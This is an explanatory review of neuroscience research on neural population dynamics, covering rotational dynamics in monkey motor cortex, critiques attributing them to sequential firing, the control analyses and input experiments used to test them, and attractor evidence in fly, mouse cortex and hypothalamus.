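While a monkey reaches for a target, the activity of its motor cortex moves along an arc in state space, and it rotates in the same direction whichever way the arm moves. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported this in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012). They concluded that motor cortex is better understood as generating movement than as encoding its direction or speed. Researchers had proposed as early as 1992 that motor cortex might be a dynamical system, but they could hardly test the idea without recordings from whole populations of neurons (Simons Foundation, 2020). Critics have since shown that neurons firing one after another can produce the same arcs.

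### From averaged firing rates to a rotation

Four monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for it. Two made straight reaches, slow or fast depending on the target's colour. The other two made straight reaches and reaches that curved around barriers. Each kind of reach counts as one *condition*, and the nine data sets contained between 27 and 108 conditions. Churchland and colleagues recorded 469 neurons with single electrodes and another 364 units with electrode arrays implanted in two of the monkeys. They averaged each neuron's firing rate over the trials of a condition, so the trajectories describe a typical reach rather than a single trial.

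Individual neurons were hard to interpret. Many neurons' firing rates rose and fell more than once during a reach, and a neuron's preferred reach while the monkey waited was almost unrelated to its preferred reach during the movement. The researchers processed the rates in four steps to look for order in the population.

1. They scaled the neurons to similar ranges, so that the most active cells would not dominate.
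2. At every moment, they subtracted each neuron's average over all conditions, leaving only the activity that differed between reaches.
3. They applied PCA and kept the first six components.
4. They took 200 milliseconds of activity, starting just before the rapid change that precedes movement, and searched the six-dimensional space for the plane with the strongest rotation.

For the last step they devised a method called *jPCA*. Let each column of $X$ be the state at one time in one condition, and let the matching column of $\dot X$ be its rate of change. The method fits

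$$\dot X = MX, \qquad M^{\mathsf T} = -M$$

A matrix that meets the condition on the right is *skew-symmetric*. Its diagonal is zero, and each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. If component 1 pushes component 2 up, component 2 pushes component 1 down equally strongly. In two dimensions only one number is free:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

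With $\omega = 1$, this is the two-neuron circuit that went round a circle of radius 4 in the first section. A skew-symmetric matrix can produce nothing but rotation, in any number of dimensions, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}|x|^2 = 2\,x^{\mathsf T} M x = 0$$

The quantity $x^{\mathsf T} M x$ is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, $x^{\mathsf T} M^{\mathsf T} x$. Because $M^{\mathsf T} = -M$, this is also $-x^{\mathsf T} M x$, so the quantity must be zero. The state's velocity, $Mx$, is therefore always at right angles to its position, and the state never moves towards or away from the origin. The eigenvalues come in imaginary pairs, $\pm i\omega$, so a six-dimensional system splits into three planes, each with its own rotation speed. The published figures show the plane with the largest $\omega$.

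Finding the best $M$ is a least-squares problem. Let $S = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $K = \dot X X^{\mathsf T}$, so that $K_{ij}$ adds up the products of component $i$'s rate of change and component $j$'s value. Without any constraint, the solution is $M = KS^{-1}$. If $M$ has to be skew-symmetric, setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$MS + SM = K - K^{\mathsf T}$$

PCA makes the components uncorrelated, so $S$ is (almost exactly) diagonal, with entries $s_i$, and both solutions become simple:

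$$M_{ij}^{\text{free}} = \frac{K_{ij}}{s_j}, \qquad M_{ij}^{\text{skew}} = \frac{K_{ij} - K_{ji}}{s_i + s_j}$$

The free matrix has 36 adjustable numbers and the skew-symmetric one has 15. Churchland and colleagues computed $R^2$, the share of the variance in $\dot X$ that each matrix explains, and divided the skew-symmetric value by the free one. A ratio near 1 means that rotation accounts for nearly all the variance a linear rule can explain, which may still be a small share of the total.

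### Why it looked like a generator

In the recordings, the skew-symmetric matrix fitted nearly as well as the free one. The plane with the fastest rotation accounted for 28 per cent of the variance on average, and two or three planes together accounted for 50 to 70 per cent. The state rotated in the same direction for opposite reaches, and whether the reach curved clockwise or anticlockwise. The state's position at the end of the waiting period determined where on the circle the rotation began. The arcs resembled those the researchers found in a swimming leech and a walking monkey, although a single reach is not rhythmic.

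Churchland and colleagues then tested whether activity that encodes movement would also rotate. They simulated one population of neurons tuned to the hand's velocity and speed, and another tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population rotated consistently. The electrical activity of the monkeys' muscles did not rotate consistently either, although it also rose and fell several times per reach. Rotation requires two patterns that stay about a quarter of a cycle apart, and these signals lacked such a pair.

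The researchers built a simple model that generates muscle activity from two rotations, one fast and one slow (2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set). Each rotation kept the same frequency for every reach and changed only in size and starting phase. Adding one coordinate of each rotation reproduced the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In both the model and the recordings, faster reaches involved larger rotations at about the same speed, whereas most theories of motor cortex imply that activity should unfold faster during faster reaches. The fastest recorded rotation ran at 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and at 12.2 and 13.5 in another. At these speeds the neural state turns through 100 to 155 degrees in 200 milliseconds, so the fitted motion covers less than half a circle.

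The paper left open whether the rotating activity is generated within motor cortex or in loops that connect motor cortex with the spinal cord and deeper brain structures. Sensory feedback could also shape the activity, but not during roughly the first 150 milliseconds, before the hand starts to move.

### Neurons that take turns

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, reanalysed the recordings from one of these monkeys, which covered 218 neurons and 108 conditions. They sorted the neurons by when their average firing rate peaked and saw a wave of activity run through the population in roughly the same order in every condition. When they divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three groups' average rates against one another, they got curved loops without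 using jPCA.

The activity of two neurons can trace a rotation even if the neurons are not connected. If one fires as $\cos t$ and the other as $\sin t$, the second peaks a quarter of a cycle after the first, and a plot of one rate against the other is a circle. An outside signal could reach one neuron a little later than the other, or the two could belong to different animals. Lebedev and colleagues point out that jPCA would find rotations in data pooled from several monkeys, even though neurons in different monkeys cannot form a circuit.

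To test the idea on a larger scale, the researchers simulated 218 neurons that each produced a single bump of activity, 1 millisecond after the neuron before. The height of the bump varied at random between conditions and neurons, and the simulation resembled motor cortex only in that the neurons peaked in sequence. At first jPCA returned noise, but it returned circles when they delayed the whole wave by 150 milliseconds in half of the conditions. It returned no circles if all the neurons peaked together, whatever the delays.

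The initial failure came from subtracting the average over conditions. The cosine and sine pair shows how this step can hide a circle or reveal one. With two conditions, A and B, the step subtracts their average from each at every moment.

| Difference between conditions | A after subtraction | B after subtraction | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | A point |
| A lags and B leads by 30 degrees | 0.5 (sin t, −cos t) | 0.5 (−sin t, cos t) | Two circular paths from opposite starting points |
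| A has 1.5 times the usual strength, B has 0.5 times | 0.5 (cos t, sin t) | 0.5 (−cos t, −sin t) | Two circular paths from opposite starting points |
| The neurons fire in the opposite order in B | (0, sin t) | (0, −sin t) | Movement back and forth along a line |

When the conditions don't differ, subtraction removes the rotation and leaves only noise for jPCA to fit. When they differ in timing, a rotation appears after subtraction. The timing shift also spreads the starting points around the circle, so the plot seems to show different initial states evolving under one rule, although the only difference is that one wave began later. In the last row, the two conditions rotate in opposite directions before subtraction, and neither rotates afterwards.

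Churchland and colleagues had defended the subtraction as conservative. They argued that if every condition follows the same loop, the data give only one view of the process and cannot separate dynamics from trivial causes. Lebedev and colleagues objected that the equation $\dot X = MX$ is supposed to describe real firing rates, so an average that changes with time would need a term in the equation and a source in the brain. The subtraction can remove a large share of the activity. When monkeys reached for and handled objects, Rouse and Schieber (2018), in *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp*, found that activity specific to the location or object was only a third the size of the activity common to all conditions.

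Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the recorded firing rates into a circle and a figure of eight, and the fit held for conditions they had left out of it. This shows that regression can produce almost any curve from a population whose activity changes steadily. It is weaker evidence against the original analysis, which was limited to six components and found a plane that captured more than a quarter of the variance. The simulated sequence is a more serious problem for that analysis because it went through the same reduction to six components and the same fitting procedure.

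### Oscillations that PCA creates

Even the principal components that enter jPCA may oscillate when no neuron does, as Shinn (2023) demonstrated in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are merely smooth or are time-shifted copies of one signal.

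The reason lies in how PCA treats similarity between moments. The time course of each component is an eigenvector of a matrix whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ measures how similar the population's activity is at times $i$ and $j$. Suppose that this similarity is 1 for a moment and itself, $\rho$ for neighbouring moments and 0 for moments further apart. An eigenvector $v$ then has to satisfy

$$v_l + \rho\,(v_{l-1} + v_{l+1}) = \lambda v_l$$

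at every time $l$. A sine wave does, because $\sin((l-1)\theta) + \sin((l+1)\theta) = 2\cos\theta\,\sin(l\theta)$. With $N$ time points, the waves that fit have $\theta = k\pi/(N+1)$, so the first component is half a wave, the second is a full wave, and so on. Plotted against each other, they leave the origin, pass through points proportional to (0.71, 1), (1, 0) and (0.71, −1), and return. Smoothness alone has produced a closed loop.

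Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, apply the same algebra to neurons sorted by peak time, where neighbours in the sequence have similar activity. They also distinguish between one trajectory curling and many conditions curling in the same direction, which a plot can easily blur. A travelling wave is sufficient for a single trajectory to curl. In their simulations, agreement across conditions depends on how much the conditions differ in overall strength compared with the irregularity within each condition. Smoothness may explain one loop, but we would not expect independent smooth noise in 108 conditions to turn the same way in all of them.

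A wave also produces the skew-symmetry that jPCA measures. Integrating by parts over one trajectory from time 0 to time $T$ gives

$$K_{ij} + K_{ji} = x_i(T)\,x_j(T) - x_i(0)\,x_j(0)$$

If activity ends where it began, the right-hand side is zero and $K$ is exactly skew-symmetric, whatever produced the activity. If all the neurons also rise and fall together, $K$ is zero and there is no rotation, but a lag between them makes $K$ non-zero. The identity holds for any smooth path, including one through the layers of a transformer. The choice of time window matters because it determines how close activity comes to its starting level. Churchland and colleagues analysed 200 milliseconds, which generally ended before activity had returned to that level, whereas Lebedev and colleagues analysed 600 milliseconds.

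Kuzmina and colleagues used the eigenvalues of $K$ to measure rotation without first reducing the data to six dimensions. They applied the measure to 59 recordings from five data sets and found a travelling wave in all five. Most of the recordings that earlier papers had described as rotating scored high. Shuffled versions of the reaching data scored low, as did Mante and colleagues' prefrontal recordings from the moving-dots task. Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that the rotations are a real property of the data, not an artefact of jPCA, but reveal only a propagating wave and nothing about the system that generates it.

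Kuzmina and colleagues disagree with the earlier paper about subtracting the average, although Lebedev is an author of both papers. They regard the subtraction as a cosmetic step that moves about half of the starting points to the opposite side. That is correct when conditions differ mainly in strength, as in the third row of the table, but not when the order of firing changes. The width of the filter that smooths the spikes, another routine choice, can matter more. In recordings of somatosensory cortex during grasping, widening it from 10 to 20 milliseconds was enough to change whether rotations appeared.

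### What each control keeps and destroys

Defenders of the dynamical view have responded with controls that scramble the data and repeat the analysis. How much these controls show depends on what the scrambling preserves. If it destroys the order in which neurons fire, the control cannot show that the rotations reflect anything more than that order.

Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS*, recorded from two people with ALS, a disease that destroys motor neurons, as they moved a cursor to eight targets with a finger on a touchpad. The plane with the strongest rotation captured 61 per cent of the variance in one person and 27 per cent in the other. The researchers then inverted each electrode's movement activity in a randomly chosen half of the conditions. This left each electrode's responses as complicated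 as before but removed their coordination with other electrodes, and the rotations disappeared. The result rules out the worry that jPCA finds circles in any complicated data, but the rotations could still come from a sequence of activity, because flipping electrodes independently also scrambles which of them lead and which follow.

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger addressed that gap in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*. They simulated 200 neurons tuned to velocity, as Churchland and colleagues had done, but gave each neuron its own delay relative to the movement, because earlier recordings suggested that real neurons have different delays. With these delays, the simulated activity rotated. The ratio of the skew-symmetric fit to the free fit was 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 they obtained for recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, so this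 measure does not distinguish a velocity code with staggered delays from the recorded activity.

To tell the two apart, they used a *covariance-matched permutation test*. For each neuron separately, they reassigned the responses to different conditions. They then kept swapping responses until the covariances between neurons were at least 95 per cent similar to the originals. This procedure preserves the delays, because every response stays with its own neuron, but it breaks up the sets of responses that different neurons gave on the same reach. Scrambled data from the tuned neurons rotated as strongly as the original (p = 0.71), but scrambled recordings from motor cortex did not (p < 0.001), and neither did scrambled data from a simulated generator.

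This directly answers the claim that the rotations reflect only the order in which neurons fire. Lebedev and colleagues suspected that such permutations make the data unsuitable for jPCA, so a lack of circles proves little. The recovery of the rotations in the tuned population counts against that suspicion, at least for this form of the test. Other limits of the test are harder to dismiss. A simulation that mixed position, velocity, acceleration and jerk with staggered delays came close to passing (p = 0.09). A genuine generator that started every reach at the same phase would fail. The test also generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions, and the human study had 8 conditions.

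Michaels and colleagues also showed that the opposite mistake is possible. They trained an RNN to produce the velocity of a reach, without building any tuning into its units. Velocity tuning fitted to the units still explained 63 per cent of the variance in an average unit, and adding up the units' preferred directions predicted the movement well. Being able to decode velocity from a circuit is therefore no evidence that the circuit works by encoding velocity.

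Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) offered a more general control in *Structure in neural population recordings*. Their method draws surrogate data from the most random distribution that shares certain simple features with the recordings. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* sets out the mathematics. If $\bar Z_{tkc}$ is the activity at time $t$ of neuron $k$ in condition $c$, after removal of the means, the surrogates match three covariance matrices on average:

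$$\Sigma^{T}_{ij} = \sum_{k,c} \bar Z_{ikc}\bar Z_{jkc}, \qquad \Sigma^{K}_{ij} = \sum_{t,c} \bar Z_{tic}\bar Z_{tjc}, \qquad \Sigma^{C}_{ij} = \sum_{t,k} \bar Z_{tki}\bar Z_{tkj}$$

The first matrix captures smoothness over time, the second correlations between neurons, and the third similarities between conditions. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people with paralysis* says the purpose is to check whether a result is surprising given these simpler features. Rotations in reaching data are stronger than those in the surrogates, so smoothness and correlation do not explain them. But because the three matrices are separate, they do not specify which of two neurons leads the other. A population whose condition-specific activity runs in a fixed sequence could therefore show stronger rotations than its surrogates without being a generator.

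| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Flip half of the conditions, separately for each electrode (Pandarinath and colleagues) | The complexity of each electrode's responses, and continuity with activity before the movement | Coordination between electrodes, including their order |
| Flip all conditions (Pandarinath and colleagues) | Coordination between electrodes | The link between the starting state and the phase of the rotation |
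| Attach one condition's movement activity to another's starting state, for all electrodes together (Pandarinath and colleagues) | Coordination between electrodes during the movement | The link between the starting state and the phase of the rotation |
| Covariance-matched permutation (Michaels and colleagues) | Each neuron's responses and delays, and most of the covariance between neurons | Which responses of different neurons belong to the same condition |
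| Surrogates with matched covariances (Elsayed and Cunningham) | Means, and separate covariances over time, neurons and conditions | Interactions among the three, including which neurons lead |

*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles of Areas M1 and V1* (2016) is a further reply, and it does not use jPCA. It compares motor cortex (M1) with primary visual cortex (V1). If neurons follow a few outside signals, every neuron's response is a mixture of the same few patterns, and the data are simplest when compared across neurons. If instead the activity obeys $\dot x = Mx$, then $x(t) = e^{Mt}x(0)$, and the matrix $e^{Mt}$ is the same in every condition. Each condition is then a mixture of a few population-wide patterns, in proportions set by the starting state, and the data are simplest when compared across conditions. All the visual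 recordings were simplest across neurons, as expected if they follow outside signals, and all the motor recordings were simplest across conditions, as expected if they follow dynamics.

### Removing the inputs

None of these statistics can show whether the changes in activity come from the circuit itself or from its inputs. An autonomous circuit needs input to set its starting state and perhaps to trigger the activity, but the trajectory should then unfold without further guidance. Experimenters can test this by changing the input during the movement.

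In *Cortical pattern generation during dexterous movement is input-driven*, Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) recorded from the motor cortex of mice during skilled reaching and manipulated the thalamus, a deep structure that relays signals to the cortex. According to *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"*, silencing the motor thalamus disrupted both the cortical trajectory and the path of the paw. The effects of stimulating the thalamic fibres that end in motor cortex depended on the frequency. At 4 pulses per second, the cortical trajectory shrank and the reach was disturbed. At 10, the paw oscillated, and at 40, it hardly moved. The rotation in state space was cut short at both of these higher frequencies.

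If motor cortex ran by itself once a movement had started, it should have completed the movement without the thalamus. The stimulation results are less decisive, because a strong artificial input could also disrupt an autonomous circuit. Silencing the thalamus might also remove a steady drive that cortical neurons need to respond at all, rather than a detailed pattern of input. But Sauerbrei and colleagues also found that thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex both helped to predict how cortical activity would change next. They concluded that several interacting brain regions generate the activity together.

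Sensory feedback could also produce the rotations. Kalidindi and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained networks to control a simulated arm while receiving signals from it. Activity rotated even in networks without recurrent connections, which cannot generate a rotation internally, because the feedback itself rotated. The position and velocity of the pendulum in the first section are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the activity of any population that receives both will trace an arc. The researchers also found rotations in the somatosensory cortex of monkeys, which receives signals from the limb.

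Feedback from the limb cannot fully explain reaching, because the neural state starts to turn before the hand moves. In *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex during voluntary limb movement* (2026), Voigt, Rau and colleagues cut the sensory nerves of the forelimb in mice. The animals could still reach, though more slowly, and the broad changes of cortical state still occurred. These changes must therefore originate in the central nervous system, even though sensory input also drives motor cortex. The central nervous system includes the thalamus and other cortical areas, so the result does not show that motor cortex is self-sufficient.

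Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, go further and attribute the changes of state during a reach mainly to outside input. They built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates, and bursts of external drive produced the transitions in these networks. This result also supports a role for outside input, but it is weaker evidence than the thalamic experiments because it comes from a model that reproduces the data. Versteeg and colleagues showed how fitting a model can lead researchers to confuse input with internal dynamics.

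Rotation is also not a general feature of motor cortex activity. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) found rotations when monkeys reached, but they used several methods and did not find similar dynamics when the monkeys grasped objects. Both movements require motor cortex and produce complicated responses in single neurons, so rotation should have appeared in both if it were simply how motor cortex drives muscles. Kuzmina and colleagues suggest that neurons fire in a fixed order during reaches, whereas the order changes from one grasp to another.

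### Trying to run the trajectory backwards

The experiments on inputs are consistent with a weaker claim, that the state of motor cortex cannot move freely and tends to follow certain paths in a certain direction. Oby and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* using a brain-computer interface, which converts recorded activity directly into the position of a cursor. Because the experimenters choose the conversion, they can reward an animal for producing a particular sequence of neural states. Earlier experiments of this kind had found limits on which activity patterns monkeys readily learn to produce. This study tested whether monkeys could produce familiar patterns in an unfamiliar order.

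The monkeys moved the cursor back and forth between two targets, A and B. In one view of state space, the neural path from A to B looked much like the path from B to A, but in another view the two paths curved apart. The researchers then made the cursor show the second view, so that the monkeys could see the curves. A direct path would also have reached the target, but the curves persisted. Next, the researchers required the monkeys to go from A to B along the usual return path, passing through the same states in reverse order, and the monkeys could not do it.

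The monkeys' failure to reverse the order of their neural states shows that the flow constrains the population, at least over the period they practised. If motor cortex could take up its usual states in any order, and reaching just happened to call for one particular order, a monkey with feedback and a reason to change should have been able to reverse it. In the cursor task, muscles and joints also did not determine which neural paths led to reward, so the limits of the arm don't explain the failure. A description of the arcs alone could not have predicted it. Much longer training might loosen the constraint.

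The experiment does not show where the constraint comes from. Motor cortex exchanges signals with the thalamus and other regions throughout a movement, and a loop through those regions could enforce a direction of flow just as well as local connections could. The evidence therefore supports constrained flow well, but it does not establish an autonomous generator inside motor cortex. The rotations cannot be used to distinguish between the two, because a sequence of inputs would produce the same rotations.

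## Attractors tested by perturbation in flies and mice

The dispute over motor cortex was about whether a circuit produces its own activity or follows its inputs. This is easier to test when the proposed mechanism is an attractor, because the experimenter can remove the input, push the state and see where it goes. Researchers have done this in the heading circuit of the fly, in the frontal cortex of mice preparing a movement, and in hypothalamic neurons that help control aggression. The evidence is strongest for the fly. The hypothalamic attractor was at first seen only in a statistical model, and such models can contain attractors that the real circuit lacks.

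### Five predictions

Khona and Fiete list five predictions of attractor models.

1. The circuit's states occupy a small part of state space.
2. After a disturbance, the state quickly returns to that part.
3. The set of states stays the same over time, across behaviours, and after informative input has stopped.
4. If the circuit adds up changes in some variable, equal changes in the variable move the state by equal distances.
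5. The wiring has a matching structure, such as a ring.

The third is essential because the one-way projection described in the first section can satisfy the first two. The fourth applies only to circuits that integrate. The fifth is strong supporting evidence, but an attractor does not strictly require it.

Sleep is a good test of the third prediction because it removes most of the sensory input that could impose a pattern. In rodents, each head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way. The population's states form a ring, and the same ring appears in REM sleep, when the head isn't turning. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal explores, also keep their relationships to one another during sleep. Place cells, which fire at particular locations, would pass a test based on dimension alone, because their joint activity lies on a low-dimensional surface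 in any one environment. But their relationships change between environments and don't last through long periods of sleep.

Pushing the state also helps locate an attractor. If a region only reads out a state held elsewhere, its activity should return to the upstream value as soon as the push ends. A lasting change means the region helps generate the attractor or lies upstream of it.

### The fly's compass

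A fly keeps track of its heading with a group of cells called E-PG neurons, whose branches fill a ring-shaped structure in the centre of its brain. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and this *bump* moves around the ring as the fly turns. A standard ring model has the form

$$\tau\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + f\Big(\sum_j w(\theta_i - \theta_j)\,r_j + I_i\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the activity of the neuron at angle $\theta_i$, $I_i$ is its outside input and $f$ is its response curve. Neighbouring neurons excite each other (positive $w$), which sustains the bump, and distant neurons inhibit each other (negative $w$), which prevents a second bump. Because the connection strength $w$ depends only on the angle between two neurons, rotating a stable bump gives another stable bump, and the rotated copies together form the ring attractor.

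With $n$ evenly spaced neurons, that argument is exact only for rotations by multiples of $360/n$ degrees, so a bump between those positions may slide. In simulations from *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, the bump settled into one of several preferred positions within three seconds of losing its input. A real ring of a few cells can therefore only approximate a continuous attractor.

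In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested the model in tethered flies flying in a virtual-reality arena. They measured calcium, which rises when neurons are active, in 16 sectors of the ring. In ten flies they saw a single bump of activity, about 90 degrees wide, that followed the fly's heading relative to the visual scene. The bump persisted in darkness but no longer followed the fly's turns, possibly because tethering removes the normal sensation of rotating.

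The researchers then used flies whose E-PG neurons also responded to laser light, and created a second bump elsewhere on the ring. As the new bump grew, the old one shrank and disappeared. After they turned the laser off, the artificial bump settled at the height of a natural one and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away, even though the visual scene could not have produced a bump there. If E-PG neurons merely copied a heading stored in another circuit, the original bump should have come back.

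Kim and colleagues also asked what kind of network could produce this behaviour. They first lit two places at once, holding one laser at a fixed power and raising the power of the other. Above some threshold, the second bump always suppressed the first, as expected if the neurons inhibit one another. The same would happen in a network where separate groups compete, but there the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. In darkness, the artificial bump instead drifted gradually through neighbouring positions, as expected in a ring attractor.

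Another test compared two ring models, one with narrow excitation and the other with broad, cosine-shaped interactions. In the broad model, a bump needs a stronger input to jump further. The researchers lit pairs of spots 90 or 180 degrees apart and found no significant difference in the laser power required (P = 0.102). This is weak evidence that the required power was equal, but the estimated input strength also matched the narrow model and was too low for the broad one.

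The circuit's wiring provides independent support. Khona and Fiete report that anatomists have mapped all of the circuit's neurons and connections, and that the circuit resembles a design theorists had proposed for integrating turns. The design has two copies of the ring. Connections are shifted slightly clockwise in one copy and anticlockwise in the other. The copies balance when the fly is not turning. A turn strengthens one of them, which pushes the bump around the ring.

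In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman, one of the researchers, called the fly's compass circuit the "clearest, cleanest example that we have" of a neural ring attractor. Rodent head-direction cells, by contrast, pass the sleep test, but nobody has measured the connections between them, according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*. The fly evidence is also limited, because other cell types probably take part in the compass. Khona and Fiete add that the circuit's full set of states may have more than one dimension, because insects may also use it to track their position.

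### A choice held in two hemispheres

The anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) is part of a mouse's frontal cortex. In a typical experiment, a cue signals which of two movements to make, and the mouse has to wait about a second before moving. During the wait, activity in ALM predicts which movement the mouse will make.

Li and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) in mice during the delay before a movement. When they silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the movement the mouse had been preparing. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended.

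Each hemisphere may store the choice as one of two stable states, like the one-bit memory in the first section. Silencing one hemisphere would then leave it near the boundary between the two basins, where a weak signal from the other hemisphere could send it back to the correct side. If both hemispheres lost the choice, neither could restore it in the other. The result is also evidence against a separate store that simply relays the choice to ALM, because such a store should have restored the pattern in both hemispheres. ALM could still depend on a loop through other regions if silencing ALM breaks that loop.

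Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend this pair of experiments as a model for research on artificial networks. Together, the experiments showed that the two hemispheres hold partly redundant stores of the choice and that each store can repair the other. Neither experiment would have shown this alone, because researchers could have concluded from silencing one hemisphere that its activity hardly mattered, or from silencing both that the choice was stored in a single place.

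Recovery after a disturbance does not show how many resting states there are. Khona and Fiete review later experiments in which activity in ALM moved towards one of two end points during the delay. After a disturbance, it usually returned to the original end point. When it crossed to the other one instead, the mouse made the wrong movement. A line attractor would have kept part of the displacement, so these results suggest two separate attractors. The end points were also similar for cues from different senses, which partly tests the third prediction. Mice need long training on the task, so the circuit probably learns these attractors.

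The same cortex behaves differently when the task changes. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, 14 mice had to judge when to lick. Silencing ALM on both sides for 0.6 seconds delayed the lick by an average of 0.47 seconds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.56). The timer appeared to pause and then continue. If the firing of ALM neurons had been the only record of elapsed time, silencing them should have erased it, so some of the record probably survived elsewhere. The researchers had to calibrate the silencing because strong silencing causes a burst of activity afterwards that can trigger a lick.

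### How a switching model yields a line attractor

Stimulating certain neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, deep in the brain, makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks, yet very few of them are active specifically during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for a signal in the whole population. They fitted a *recurrent switching linear dynamical system* to existing calcium recordings from mice that had met an intruder in their home cage. Researchers have since fitted models of this family to reasoning text written by language models.

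The model has three equations:

$$P(z_{t+1}=k \mid z_t=j, x_t, u_t) \propto \exp(R_k x_t + W_k u_t + r_{jk})$$

$$x_t = A_{z_t}x_{t-1} + V_{z_t}u_t + b_{z_t}$$

$$y_t = Cx_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The model describes the recorded activity $y_t$ using a few hidden variables $x_t$, which the matrix $C$ maps onto the recorded neurons, plus noise $\varepsilon_t$. A hidden regime $z_t$ determines which linear rule updates $x_t$. Each regime has its own matrix $A$, response $V$ to the outside input $u_t$, and constant term $b$. The model is called "recurrent" because the term $R_k x_t$ in the first equation makes the next regime depend on the current position in state space. Without this term, the regime would switch with fixed probabilities unless outside input changed them.

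Fitting the model means estimating the hidden states, the regimes and all the parameters from $y$ and $u$. The exact calculation is impractical, so the program uses variational inference, an approximation that raises a lower bound on the probability of the data. Nair and colleagues chose the number of regimes and dimensions by testing on data left out of the fit. For six mice, they needed three or four regimes and seven or eight dimensions. The inputs were the distance between the animals and the angle at which the resident faced the intruder. They also started the model from an observed state and compared its short-term forecast with what happened next. The forecast scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

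The line attractor comes from the eigenvalues of $A$. Consider one regime, without the input or the constant push. A displacement $a$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then shrinks by the same factor at every step, so $a_t = \lambda^t a_0$. The time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its initial size is the *time constant*

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

measured in steps. An eigenvalue near 1 means a decay rate near zero and a long time constant. If one dimension has a long time constant and the rest have short ones, the state quickly falls onto a line and then hardly moves along it. Nair and colleagues call this an approximate line attractor, because the state still slowly decays.

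Small errors in $\lambda$ can change the time constant greatly. At 15 frames per second, the rate of some of the recordings, a time constant of 100 seconds corresponds to $\lambda = 0.99933$. Subtracting 0.001 reduces the time constant to 40 seconds. Adding 0.001 makes the activity grow instead of decay, but the formula still gives a positive time constant because it takes an absolute value.

The constant push $b$ can also produce a slow ramp in the model without any evidence accumulating. Along the slow direction, the state approaches a single resting point at $b/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.99933$ and a push of 0.001 per frame, that point is 1.5 units away, and the state climbs towards it over minutes.

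To compare animals, Nair and colleagues defined a line attractor score,

$$\text{score} = \log_2\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants. Time constants of 100 and 20 seconds give a score of 2.3. The main text of the paper takes any score above zero as a sign of a line attractor, but the score cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two time constants are equal. The methods section has a stricter threshold of 1, which requires the slowest dimension to last at least twice as long as the next. Neither threshold requires a long memory, since time constants of 2 seconds and half a second give a score of 2.

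The score is more useful for comparing regions. In the medial preoptic area, which helps control mating, the same method gave scores close to zero, and activity rotated as males moved from sniffing to mounting. A rotation comes from a pair of eigenvalues of equal magnitude, so their time constants are identical. If that pair is the slowest, the score is exactly zero.

### What the aggression signal tracked

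In the regime where most attacks occurred, one dimension had an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds. It accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variance in neural activity, and about a fifth of the neurons contributed to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average value was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to show dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. Individual attacks lasted about 5 seconds, while the regime lasted about 80 seconds, so the signal did not simply follow the movements of fighting. A similar slow dimension appeared in models fitted without the distance and angle inputs.

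However, encounters tend to escalate in the same order, so any signal that rises with time will separate sniffing from attack. To try to exclude chance drift, Nair and colleagues set a threshold in one mouse and applied it to the others, where it still separated the behaviours. This rules out drifts that differ from mouse to mouse, but not a steady rise common to all the mice.

Changing the intruder was a natural perturbation. After the researchers removed the first male, activity stayed high and decayed over tens of seconds. When they introduced a second male 30 to 60 seconds later, the state jumped away from the line and then returned close to where it had been.

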